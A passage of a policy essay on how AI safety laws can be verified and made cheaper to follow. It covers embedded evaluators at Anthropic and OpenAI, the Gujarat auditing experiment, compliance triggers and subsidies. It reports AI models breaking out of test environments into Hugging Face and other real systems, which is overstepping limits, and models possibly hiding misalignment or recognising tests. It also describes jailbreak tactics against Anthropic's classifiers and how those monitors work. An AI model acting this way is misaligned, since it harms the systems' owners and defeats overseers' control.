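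But the pressure to strengthen SB 53 came mainly from a hack that the law didn't cover and that the public learned about by other means. California might have reacted just as quickly without the law, though it would have had to write one from scratch. SB 53 was therefore a modest base for later legislation and a poor source of evidence, even though providing evidence was supposed to be its main purpose. It was probably better than no law, mostly because it costs little and few people seem to have relied on it.

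That judgment assumes legislators have time to strengthen SB 53. An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 takes effect in January 2028, and Mowshowitz thinks AI that improves itself could be less than a year away. If he is right, a stronger law may come too late to matter.

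## Can outside checking keep implementers honest?

For most of the older rules that held up, outsiders could measure compliance themselves. This suggests that a costly requirement's survival depends less on its cost than on whether someone independent can see if companies are meeting it, but a few hand-picked cases aren't enough to establish that. A better test would keep a rule and its cost the same and change only the checking. Economists did roughly this in India between 2009 and 2011.

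### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting factories to get a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure air and water pollution on three visits and report to the state regulator. The regulator could decertify dishonest auditors, and it could close polluting plants or cut off their electricity. But regulators, auditors and factory owners all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

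Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants in two industrial regions. They put about half of them, chosen at random, under a different system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
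- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These colleges never audited this class of plant themselves, so they weren't competing for the same clients.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

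Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant meeting the standard, often by a suspiciously small margin. The new system cut false readings by about 80%, to roughly 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one, where their income did not depend on pleasing the plant.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which would move a typical plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd if pollution followed a bell curve. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. They had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

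Nobody had tightened the pollution limits or raised the penalties, so the same rule did more good because the checking was better. This is strong evidence that checking matters, but the experiment can't show that it matters more than cost, which didn't vary, or which of the four changes had the largest effect. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on each other. A plant could still bribe an assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and repeated readings would help less if auditors still needed the plant to rehire them. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

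Honest audits worked in Gujarat partly because the regulator could act on them. Suppose better checking raises the chance of catching Larkfield faking its sixty-day test from 5% to 50%. In California, the expected fine for one violation would rise from $50,000 to $500,000 at most, far less than the $200 million in extra sales. Under the EU's maximum fine, it would rise from $30 million to $300 million, enough to outweigh the extra sales but not the lead over honest rivals.

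### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings.

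The argument for working inside the company is that outsiders used to arrive too late, often testing only the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that such a test couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face hack, which arose much earlier in development. Testing the finished model also reveals little about the company, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to warnings.

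METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports. In a May review, METR (2026) examined the claim that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. Based on Anthropic's report alone, it would probably have disagreed.

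The October review covered a different danger, that a misaligned model might act against the company's wishes in a high-stakes setting. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

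METR and Anthropic therefore reached the same conclusion for different reasons. If the models were safe mainly because their abilities were limited, that reassurance will not last as they improve. METR's review was fairly light, however. It relied only on Anthropic's internal report and took place before the new access began. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

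With deeper access, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

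Larkfield's staff faced a similarly close call over whether to pause. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's estimate was dishonest, but without an outsider who had read both versions, the public wouldn't have known how close the call was.

Just preparing for an outside check can reveal problems. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The company might eventually have found the fourth case anyway, but it found the case in August because it had to hand over the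 files.

### OpenAI's narrower version

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published two months later, names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their work is more limited than the pledge suggested. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the company's controls. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

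Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually transparent about the pilot's terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for more access. It can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce can tell the public which access requests OpenAI refused, and it will give the full report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

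Apollo's terms also bar its evaluators from publishing what OpenAI employees tell them in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, but it can ask evaluators to delay publication.

Transluce itself says the access isn't comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and deserves some credit for doing this voluntarily. But he thinks the company appears to be retreating from the pledge, and that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Transluce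 expects broader access in early 2027, so the pilot may be a first step.

### How the new arrangements compare with Gujarat

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who repeats the work | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Almost nobody | The plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineering colleges, for a fifth of readings | The plant and the regulator |
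| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's criteria rule out financial dependence on it | No equivalent | The public, after redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | Transluce, with computing from OpenAI | No equivalent | A board committee in full, the public after redactions |

The AI companies have mostly solved the problem of payment, since an evaluator who takes no fee can't lose one by writing a harsh report. But evaluators can still lose their access, which an organisation like METR or Transluce probably values more than money. A developer that chooses its own evaluators can replace a critical one with a friendlier one the next year, much as Gujarat's plants could.

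In one respect, these evaluators are more like the engineering colleges than the auditors: the developer tests its own model and writes its own risk report, the evaluators check some of that work, and nobody routinely checks the evaluators. The state comptroller's review of New York's hiring law shows how much a second check can find.

Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, so a developer won't be able to avoid one by ending a voluntary agreement. The law makes the developer responsible for getting audited, so the developer will presumably hire and pay the auditor. If so, Illinois will start with roughly the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. An honest auditor should at least be able to do the job, since checking whether a company follows its own framework is easier than judging risk, as METR does.

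California's AB 1 would go further by putting embedded evaluators into law. Mowshowitz summarises the bill as SB 53 with these evaluators and "actual enforcement". It also has clauses on penalties and emergency shutdowns, lowers the computing threshold from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵, and treats AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general, who sponsors only a few bills a year, is sponsoring it.

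If AB 1 passes, a developer could no longer dismiss evaluators because it disliked their findings. The law's effect would depend heavily on details that legislators often change. If developers end up choosing and paying the evaluators, California would be mandating Gujarat's old system, with better access. If penalties stay near SB 53's $1 million, developers would face little financial threat from the evaluators' findings. Legislators removed an outside-evaluation duty from SB 53 in 2025, so the one in AB 1 may not survive either, though the incidents of 2026 have improved its chances.

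### Too few checkers, and too friendly?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Connections like these might require an accountant to decline an audit.

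The Gujarat results partly address the concern about independence. Audit firms there reported more honestly because the researchers changed who assigned and paid them, even though their staff and social ties stayed the same. METR has also criticised Anthropic in public, but it agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three of this year's reviews. Either low risk or a sympathetic reviewer could explain that agreement. A second team with no ties to METR could help show which explanation is right.

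The objection about authority is harder to answer while the arrangement stays voluntary. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an earlier note, said that METR never meant to claim it was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". A law like AB 1 could supply the authority METR lacks.

A law wouldn't immediately supply more qualified evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while METR alone is now working at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If METR has a blind spot, the checks at both companies may miss the same problems. Evaluators also move between employers. Ziosi and colleagues urge California to build up its supply of evaluators. One co-author of their report has since joined Anthropic, another is now at the state office that receives SB 53's incident reports, and an adviser is now at OpenAI. None of this implies bad faith, but a regulator would struggle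 to find experts who have never worked with a developer and don't hope to.

Random re-checks are also weaker when each auditor writes few reports. An auditor in Gujarat who faked ten readings, each with a 20% chance of being re-measured, had an 89% chance that at least one would be. If a regulator re-checked whole AI audit reports at the same rate, an auditor who wrote one report a year would face only a 20% chance of a re-check that year. The regulator could instead re-check every report, or re-check randomly chosen test results within each one. With five or six developers, it should be able to afford either.

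### Secrets

Outside reviewers with more access also learn more that they can't publish. In the spring, METR examined the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. By November, METR had much deeper access at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

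That is a respectable reason, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could make the race more dangerous. Anthropic also let METR publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But the same information is commercially valuable, which gave Anthropic another motive to withhold it, and the public can't tell how much each motive mattered.

Gujarat's audits went to the regulator, not the newspapers, so checking can change behaviour without publication. It matters more that somebody with the power to act receives the full report. At OpenAI, that is a committee of the foundation's board. This is better than nobody, but the committee is still part of the organisation under review. A state agency would be more independent, if it could keep the report confidential.

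Secrecy creates another problem that a confidential copy doesn't fix. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. Other researchers need to see the evidence to assess whether METR's methods are any good.

### What the checking itself costs

Evaluators' pay is a minor expense for a frontier developer. Six evaluators at Larkfield would cost $3 million a year, at $500,000 each including overheads. Larkfield loses about $3.3 million in sales for each day a release is delayed. The company's engineers would also spend time answering questions and finding records, but the main expense of an audit comes from delaying the release. Evaluators who work inside the company throughout the year can do much of their checking before the model is ready.

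The political cost may be larger. In the earlier comparison of two bills, the costly rule had a 50% chance of being hollowed out and was worth 10.5, against 13.0 for the cheap one. Suppose good outside checks cut that chance to 30%. The costly rule would then be worth 53 once adopted instead of 35, and its expected value would rise to 15.9, ahead of the cheap rule. But developers fought hard against outside evaluation in New York. If adding it reduced the bill's chance of passing from 30% to below about 25%, the cheap rule would be ahead again. For legislators, the checks are worth adding unless they cost the bill more than about a sixth of its chances. (These are the same invented numbers as before, so only the rough size means anything.)

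### What can an outsider actually verify?

The remaining objection, and the most serious, is that AI safety is hard to measure. Inspectors in Gujarat could agree on how much sulphur dioxide came out of a chimney, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or just taught them to do well on the tests.

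This problem is much worse for some requirements than for others:

| Requirement | What a checker can examine | How confident the checker can be |
|---|---|---|
| File a report on time | The date of the filing | Almost certain |
| Stay under a limit on computing use | Usage records, data centre bills | High, if the checker knows of every site |
| Give outside testers sixty days and full access | Login records, the testers' own account | High |
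| Protect the model's weights from thieves | Access lists, practice break-ins | Good for ordinary criminals, poor for the strongest states |
| Block help with biological weapons | Attempts to jailbreak the version customers use | Moderate, since another attacker may find what the checker missed |
| Build a model that is aligned | Tests, training records, monitoring data | Low |

Larkfield could fake a security audit or a computing report only by hiding physical equipment or altering records that other companies also hold. California's SB 27, introduced on the same day as AB 1, relies on this difficulty when it limits how developers may use their computing power. For requirements in the top half of the table, well-paid checkers whom the developer didn't choose could probably achieve much of what similar checkers did in Gujarat.

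Alignment is different because even an honest, expert checker with full access has to rely on judgment. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. Its evidence is Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, and the results of alignment tests. It acknowledges that the models may be better at covert action, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. A reviewer can find gaps in an argument like this but has no way to measure whether the conclusion is right.

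Outside checkers can still be useful, as METR's reviews made it harder for Anthropic to overstate its case. But none of the reviews certifies that the models are safe, and the danger of false assurance is greatest if legislators or customers read one that way.

If legislators require only what they can verify, they may end up with duties that do little, as happened with Ontario's checklists. A checker can easily confirm that testers had full access to a model for sixty days, but the test is worthless if the testers don't know what to look for. The claim about independent checking therefore holds best for a costly duty whose safety benefit follows fairly directly from something a checker can see, such as a cap on computing power or a locked-down copy of the weights. When the duty is to make the model itself trustworthy, independent checkers can keep developers honest about the evidence, but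 the evidence may still be too weak to show whether the developer has succeeded.

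## Can a requirement be made cheaper without being made weaker?

Outside checks make compliance harder to fake. Developers and legislators can also reduce the temptation to fake it by making honest compliance cheaper, as long as they keep the part of the requirement that protects people.

Some of the burdens a requirement imposes are overhead, such as the computing power that runs a filter, the staff time spent on reports, and the harmless requests that the filter wrongly refuses. Other burdens are the safety measure itself. If a rule makes a developer wait six months before releasing a dangerous model, so that hospitals and software companies can prepare, the wait itself protects people. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the requirement would protect people just as well without the burden. A filter would block just as many dangerous requests if computing power were free, but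 hospitals and software companies would not have time to prepare if the wait were cut to a day.

Larkfield's sixty-day test has both kinds of cost. Suppose the outside team spends the first twenty days waiting for accounts, documents and a working copy of the model. Larkfield could prepare all this in advance and release the model twenty days sooner, saving about $67 million of the $200 million without reducing the testing. Cutting any of the other forty days would leave the team less time to find the danger.

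In the earlier model, halving the costly rule's cost from 20 to 10 raises its expected value only from 10.5 to 12 if nothing else changes. The gain is larger if the lower cost also changes how people respond. If the chance of adoption rises from 30% to 40% and the chance of hollowing out falls from 50% to 40%, the expected value is 20. But if legislators save the same 10 by weakening the measure, so that its benefit falls from 100 to 50, the expected value is 8 even with those better odds.

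### The falling cost of jailbreak filters

The clearest example of cutting overhead is the classifiers Anthropic built under its own Responsible Scaling Policy to stop jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a prototype that checked requests and answers separately. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people tried, for more than 3,000 hours in total, and nobody succeeded.

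However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which no customer would accept. Anthropic then built a practical version that added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and refused an extra 0.38% of conversations. In the paper, Anthropic tested this version only against automated attacks, so the result against human attackers applies only to the prototype. The practical version blocked over 95% of the automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

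Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that people soon got to attack a more usable system in a week-long public demo. The demo covered chemical weapons, as the practical version did. After roughly 3,700 hours of attempts by 339 people, one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Attackers had been scattering a forbidden question across a computer program, or having the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so the team first built an "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with the request. It took 50% more computing power than the older design.

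The savings came from running the compute-heavy classifier less often. In the final system, a probe checks all traffic by doing a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces while writing its answer. In an example based on Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or part of one), while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe sends only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to the compute-heavy classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable because a flagged exchange gets a second check rather than an automatic refusal.

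Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, counting a flaw as serious if one attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused | Attempts by human testers | Serious flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
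| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Final version | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the remaining computing overhead at roughly 1%, about 29 times lower than in the 2025 design. The paper's headline figure of 40-fold compares the final version with the exchange classifier. Its reported 87% drop in refusals compares a rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. In the newer paper's own comparison, however, refusals fell by about a third.

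The evidence on robustness is good but not conclusive. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak. If that version were as easy to break as the 2025 design, they would have found about 3.7 serious flaws on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it were twice as easy to break, they would almost never have found so few. The filters therefore got much cheaper without getting much weaker, and they probably got stronger. However, the groups of testers attacked different models and faced somewhat different questions and rewards.

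Paid testers can also miss flaws. They found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage version, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The one serious flaw in the final version took 30 hours to find, three times Habryka's estimate for jailbreaking a current model. That is still not long for someone planning a biological attack.

Lower overhead also weakens the motive to cheat. If Larkfield spends $4 billion a year running its models, secretly switching off filters with a 23.7% overhead would save about $950 million, compared with $40 million at a 1% overhead. But a developer can also reduce wrong refusals by making its filters less sensitive, which lets more dangerous requests through. Customers would notice only that the model refused less often, so a regulator should ask for both the rate of wrong refusals and the rate of dangerous requests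 that get through.

### Saving expensive safeguards for dangerous tasks

*Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (Gooen, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Gooen argues that the usual worry about careless competitors assumes a company pays the safety tax on every task, when it could use expensive, specialised agents only for the less than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk.

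Suppose a safeguard makes a task cost ten times as much, perhaps because several other models check each step. Using it for every task would raise Larkfield's costs by 900%. Using it for 1% of tasks would raise them by only 9%, because the average cost per task would be 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09 times the original.

This assumes someone has sorted the tasks perfectly. Suppose Larkfield's agents do a million tasks, 10,000 of them dangerous, and software sorts them. If the software catches 90% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, 28,800 tasks get the safeguard and costs rise by about 26%. Most of the extra money goes on false alarms. Larkfield could make the software less sensitive, so that it wrongly flags only 0.2% of harmless tasks but catches only 60% of dangerous ones. Costs then rise by about 7%, and 4,000 dangerous tasks go ahead without the safeguard.

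Larkfield could still truthfully report that every task it classified as dangerous got the full treatment. By misclassifying tasks, it would comply in name only, much like New York employers who decide that the hiring law doesn't cover their software. The developer shouldn't make the final decision about which tasks are dangerous, since it saves money whenever it calls one harmless.

An outside checker could draw 1,000 tasks at random from those that Larkfield called harmless. About four of them would be dangerous in this example, so a competent checker would probably notice the problem. But if only ten tasks in a million could cause a catastrophe, a sample of that size would almost certainly miss them all.

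Sorting is easier when it depends on what an agent can access. A rule could require the safeguard for any agent that can copy a model's weights or change the code that trains the next model, and a checker could confirm this from access records. But an agent may be able to access more than its developer thinks. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from what was supposed to be a closed test environment.

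### Rules that wait for automation

AI could also do some of the compliance work. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI systems to take over much of the testing, monitoring and reporting that safety rules require. The two authors generally disagree about how heavily to regulate AI, but both see promise in an "automatability trigger", where a legislature would pass a rule now that takes effect only when AI can largely automate compliance at an acceptable price.

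Their example is a bill to fine anyone who exports, without authorisation, the weights of a model that could greatly help a novice engineer a pathogen. Testing for this ability relies heavily on human experts, which a small developer may struggle to afford. The bill would take effect a month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that a suitable automated test existed. The test would have to miss no more than 1% of dangerous models, wrongly flag no more than 1% of safe ones, and cost at most $10,000 per model. (The figures are placeholders for legislators to change.)

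Automation mostly cuts overhead. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that it can't shorten a waiting period or provide physical security at a data centre, and that some tests need people. So it would do little to ease a rule like Larkfield's, where the main burden is delay, unless automated testers could do the same work in fewer days.

Companies are already automating compliance with other laws. The startup Petual says that more than 50 public companies use its AI software for Sarbanes-Oxley, the American law on financial reporting (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Startup Petual raises $25 million for its AI tools*). But software that makes honest paperwork cheap can do the same for dishonest paperwork. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, describes an anonymous former client's allegations that another compliance startup, Delve, generated fake compliance reports and used auditors that were fronts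 for dubious foreign certifiers. These are only allegations, but cheaper paperwork can increase the incentive to cheat. If an honest test costs 20 and a convincing pretence costs 5, faking it saves 15. If AI then writes the paperwork for nothing and the honest test still costs 20, faking it saves 20.

People can also learn to satisfy an automated test without doing what it is meant to measure. In the bounty programme for Anthropic's prototype filters, a language model graded the answers that participants extracted. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants had mostly exploited the grading instead of getting past the filters, for example by extracting very long answers that scored well because of their length. Larkfield would have far more than $15,000 to gain from fooling an approved testing tool. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest presuming that companies comply if they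 use such tools properly, but would deny this presumption to any company that manipulated the tool or gave it misleading information.

The trigger might also never fire. Even a test that caught every dangerous model would have to be tried on about 300 of them before anyone could be 95% confident that it missed no more than 1%. Far fewer than that exist. The rule would remain law but never apply to anyone unless researchers trained more such models for testing, which would itself be dangerous, or the Secretary accepted weaker evidence.

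A New Jersey law passed in 2002 required all handguns sold in the state to be ones that only their owners could fire. The requirement would apply within 30 months of such guns becoming available anywhere in the country. According to Giffords, a gun-control group, the law was in effect from 2003 to 2019 but the state never implemented it. One pistol that might have met the law's condition worked only near a special wristwatch. Courthouse News reports that the state's attorney general ruled it out because anyone could fire it within ten inches of the watch.

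The trigger may even have delayed the development of smart guns. MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide* (2014) partly attributes their absence from American shops to the law, since their arrival there could have set off the mandate. In 2019 legislators softened the law so that, once a viable smart gun reached the market, gun shops would only have to stock one. The Trace (2023) reported that even this requirement might not take effect, partly because the maker of a promising new model didn't want it to.

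O'Keefe and Frazier expect a trigger to speed up the development of AI compliance tools, because the toolmakers would gain a market when the rule took effect. That is plausible for independent companies. But frontier developers may be best placed to build a reliable test for dangerous biological abilities, and building it would help bring into force a rule that binds them. O'Keefe and Frazier also concede that a trigger could come too late if dangerous abilities arrive before the tools do.

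### Paying developers to comply

When a requirement's overhead can't be cut much further, a government can still pay part of the cost. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, compares subsidies with audits and fines. In the model, one company provides an AI system to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Both the provider and the firms can pay for extra safety training. The provider may invest too little because its fees capture only part of the benefit.

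A simplified version with one firm shows how the policies differ. Suppose that accidents cost the firm 100/k, where k is the amount of safety training, and that each unit of training costs 1. The firm's total cost is 100/k + k, which is lowest when k is 10. A government that wants about 14.1 units can get them in several ways:

| Policy | Safety training | Cost to the firm | Cost to the government | Total |
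|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Subsidy for half the training | 14.1 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |
| Fines that double the cost of accidents | 14.1 | 28.3 | −7.1 | 21.2 |
| Audits that enforce a minimum of 14.1 | 14.1 | 21.2 | 0 | 21.2 |

All three policies achieve the same safety at the same total cost. That total excludes the cost of running the audits and the harm to customers, which is the reason to want more safety than the firm would choose. The subsidy only shifts cost from the developer to the public. This can still be worthwhile, because the developer is usually the one that lobbies against a rule and later decides how faithfully to follow it. Tsoy adds that audits and fines reduce profits and might slow the adoption of AI, while subsidies raise both safety and profits but need public money.

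Laufer and colleagues found that a weak minimum standard could reduce safety investment, but in Tsoy's model minimum standards never do. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. So whether a weak standard reduces safety investment may depend on details that differ between markets.

Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement, so it can't show how a subsidy would work for a company like Larkfield. A $200 million subsidy would cover the sales Larkfield loses during its sixty-day test, but not the $1.6 billion it would lose by testing alone while its rivals pulled ahead. A subsidy therefore makes more sense alongside a rule that binds both Larkfield and its rivals.

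Subsidies can also pay for nominal compliance. If Larkfield took the $200 million, ran a token test and released its model without the delay, it would keep the whole payment and lose no sales. Cheating would leave it $200 million better off than honest testing, just as it would without a subsidy. If the subsidy were for safety staff or computing power, Larkfield could relabel ordinary product testing as safety work. The government could withhold the money until outside testers confirmed that they had had full access for all sixty days. Counting sales alone, Larkfield would then gain nothing by skipping the test, because the lost subsidy would equal the extra sales. If it also couldn't release the model without that confirmation, cheating would leave it worse off than honest testing.

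## Which policy designs hedge between the two failures?

Cheaper compliance and better checking make any requirement more likely to succeed. But legislators who write a strict rule still can't know whether it will fail to pass, or pass and then lose its effect. Six designs can limit the damage if legislators guess wrong. The table compares each one with a plain version of the same costly rule. Its entries are judgments, because AI laws are too new for most of these designs to have been tested.

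| Design | Chance of adoption | Chance of hollowing out | Benefit that survives | How implementers could empty it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap floor, with a costly layer on a trigger | Higher | Higher for the layer | At least part of the floor | Never admit that a model has met the trigger |
| Duties that start once rivals have them too | Higher | Lower once in force | Nothing until the start | Point to a rival that hasn't joined |
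| Only the largest developers covered | Higher | Low at first, then rising | Most of it, while large models hold most of the danger | Work just below the threshold |
| Limits an agency can adjust within bounds | Uncertain | Depends on the agency | Whatever the loosest permitted limit achieves | Lobby the agency or bury it in objections |
| Penalties that exceed the gain from a breach | Somewhat lower | Lower | Little change | Hide the breach or dispute the gain |
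| Weakening harder than strengthening | Lower | Lower, at least formally | Lasts longer | Create exemptions |

### A cheap floor with a costly layer

A legislature can require inexpensive measures of every frontier developer now, such as safety frameworks and incident reports, and add expensive duties that take effect only when a model becomes dangerous enough or something goes wrong. Legislators who think the danger is distant can vote for this because they expect the expensive duties to stay inactive. If developers comply with those duties in name only, the inexpensive measures may still do some good.

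Suppose one bill combines the costly and cheap rules from the earlier example. If developers comply with the costly rule in name only, the cheap rule still has a 70% chance of delivering its benefit of 30, so the expected benefit is at least 21 instead of 10. If the trigger fires, the bill is worth about 40, compared with 35 for the costly rule alone. The bill has a higher expected value than the cheap rule alone if its chance of adoption is above about a third.

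The trigger is the weak part because a developer that tests its own models can keep concluding that they fall just below the threshold, as Karnofsky felt pressure to do at Anthropic. If Larkfield avoided the trigger this way half the time, the combined bill would be worth only about 21, which is still more than the cheap rule's 16.3.

A developer would find it harder to fudge a score that outsiders calculate, though outsiders can't score a model that its developer keeps private. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes requiring developers to devote a quarter of their computing power to safety once a model reaches 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. ptd cites an estimate that AI will outperform top human experts at about 210, so the requirement would start very late.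 ptd admits this, but thinks companies might accept such a commitment and that it would set a precedent for stricter ones.

The effect of an incident trigger depends on what counts as an incident. *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or they gained access to outside networks. A trigger that counted all of these would have fired dozens of times, while one that required mass casualties would never have fired. Developers would presumably lobby for the mass-casualty threshold, which offers no protection against a first catastrophe.

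### Waiting for rivals

A law can also delay its costly duties until a company's rivals face the same ones, much as Anthropic now recommends its most expensive safeguards to the whole industry without promising to adopt them alone. Running the sixty-day test alone would cost Larkfield about $1.8 billion, $1.6 billion of it from falling behind rivals. If the duty starts only when it also binds those rivals, the test would cost Larkfield about $200 million, so the company has less reason to fight the bill.

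A national law already binds domestic rivals, so a clause like this matters mainly for state laws and foreign competition. Such a clause can cause long delays. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, took more than seven years to come into force because it needed ratification by countries with a large enough share of emissions.

A single holdout can block a rule that takes effect only if every jurisdiction adopts it. If five jurisdictions each have an independent 80% chance of adopting the rule, the chance that all five do is only 33%, but the chance that at least four do is 74%. Legislators can therefore make the rule much more likely to take effect by tolerating one holdout, though developers there would keep racing. Legislators would also have to specify who decides whether a foreign rule is equivalent, because otherwise Larkfield's lawyers will argue that no foreign rule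 is.

### Sparing the smaller companies

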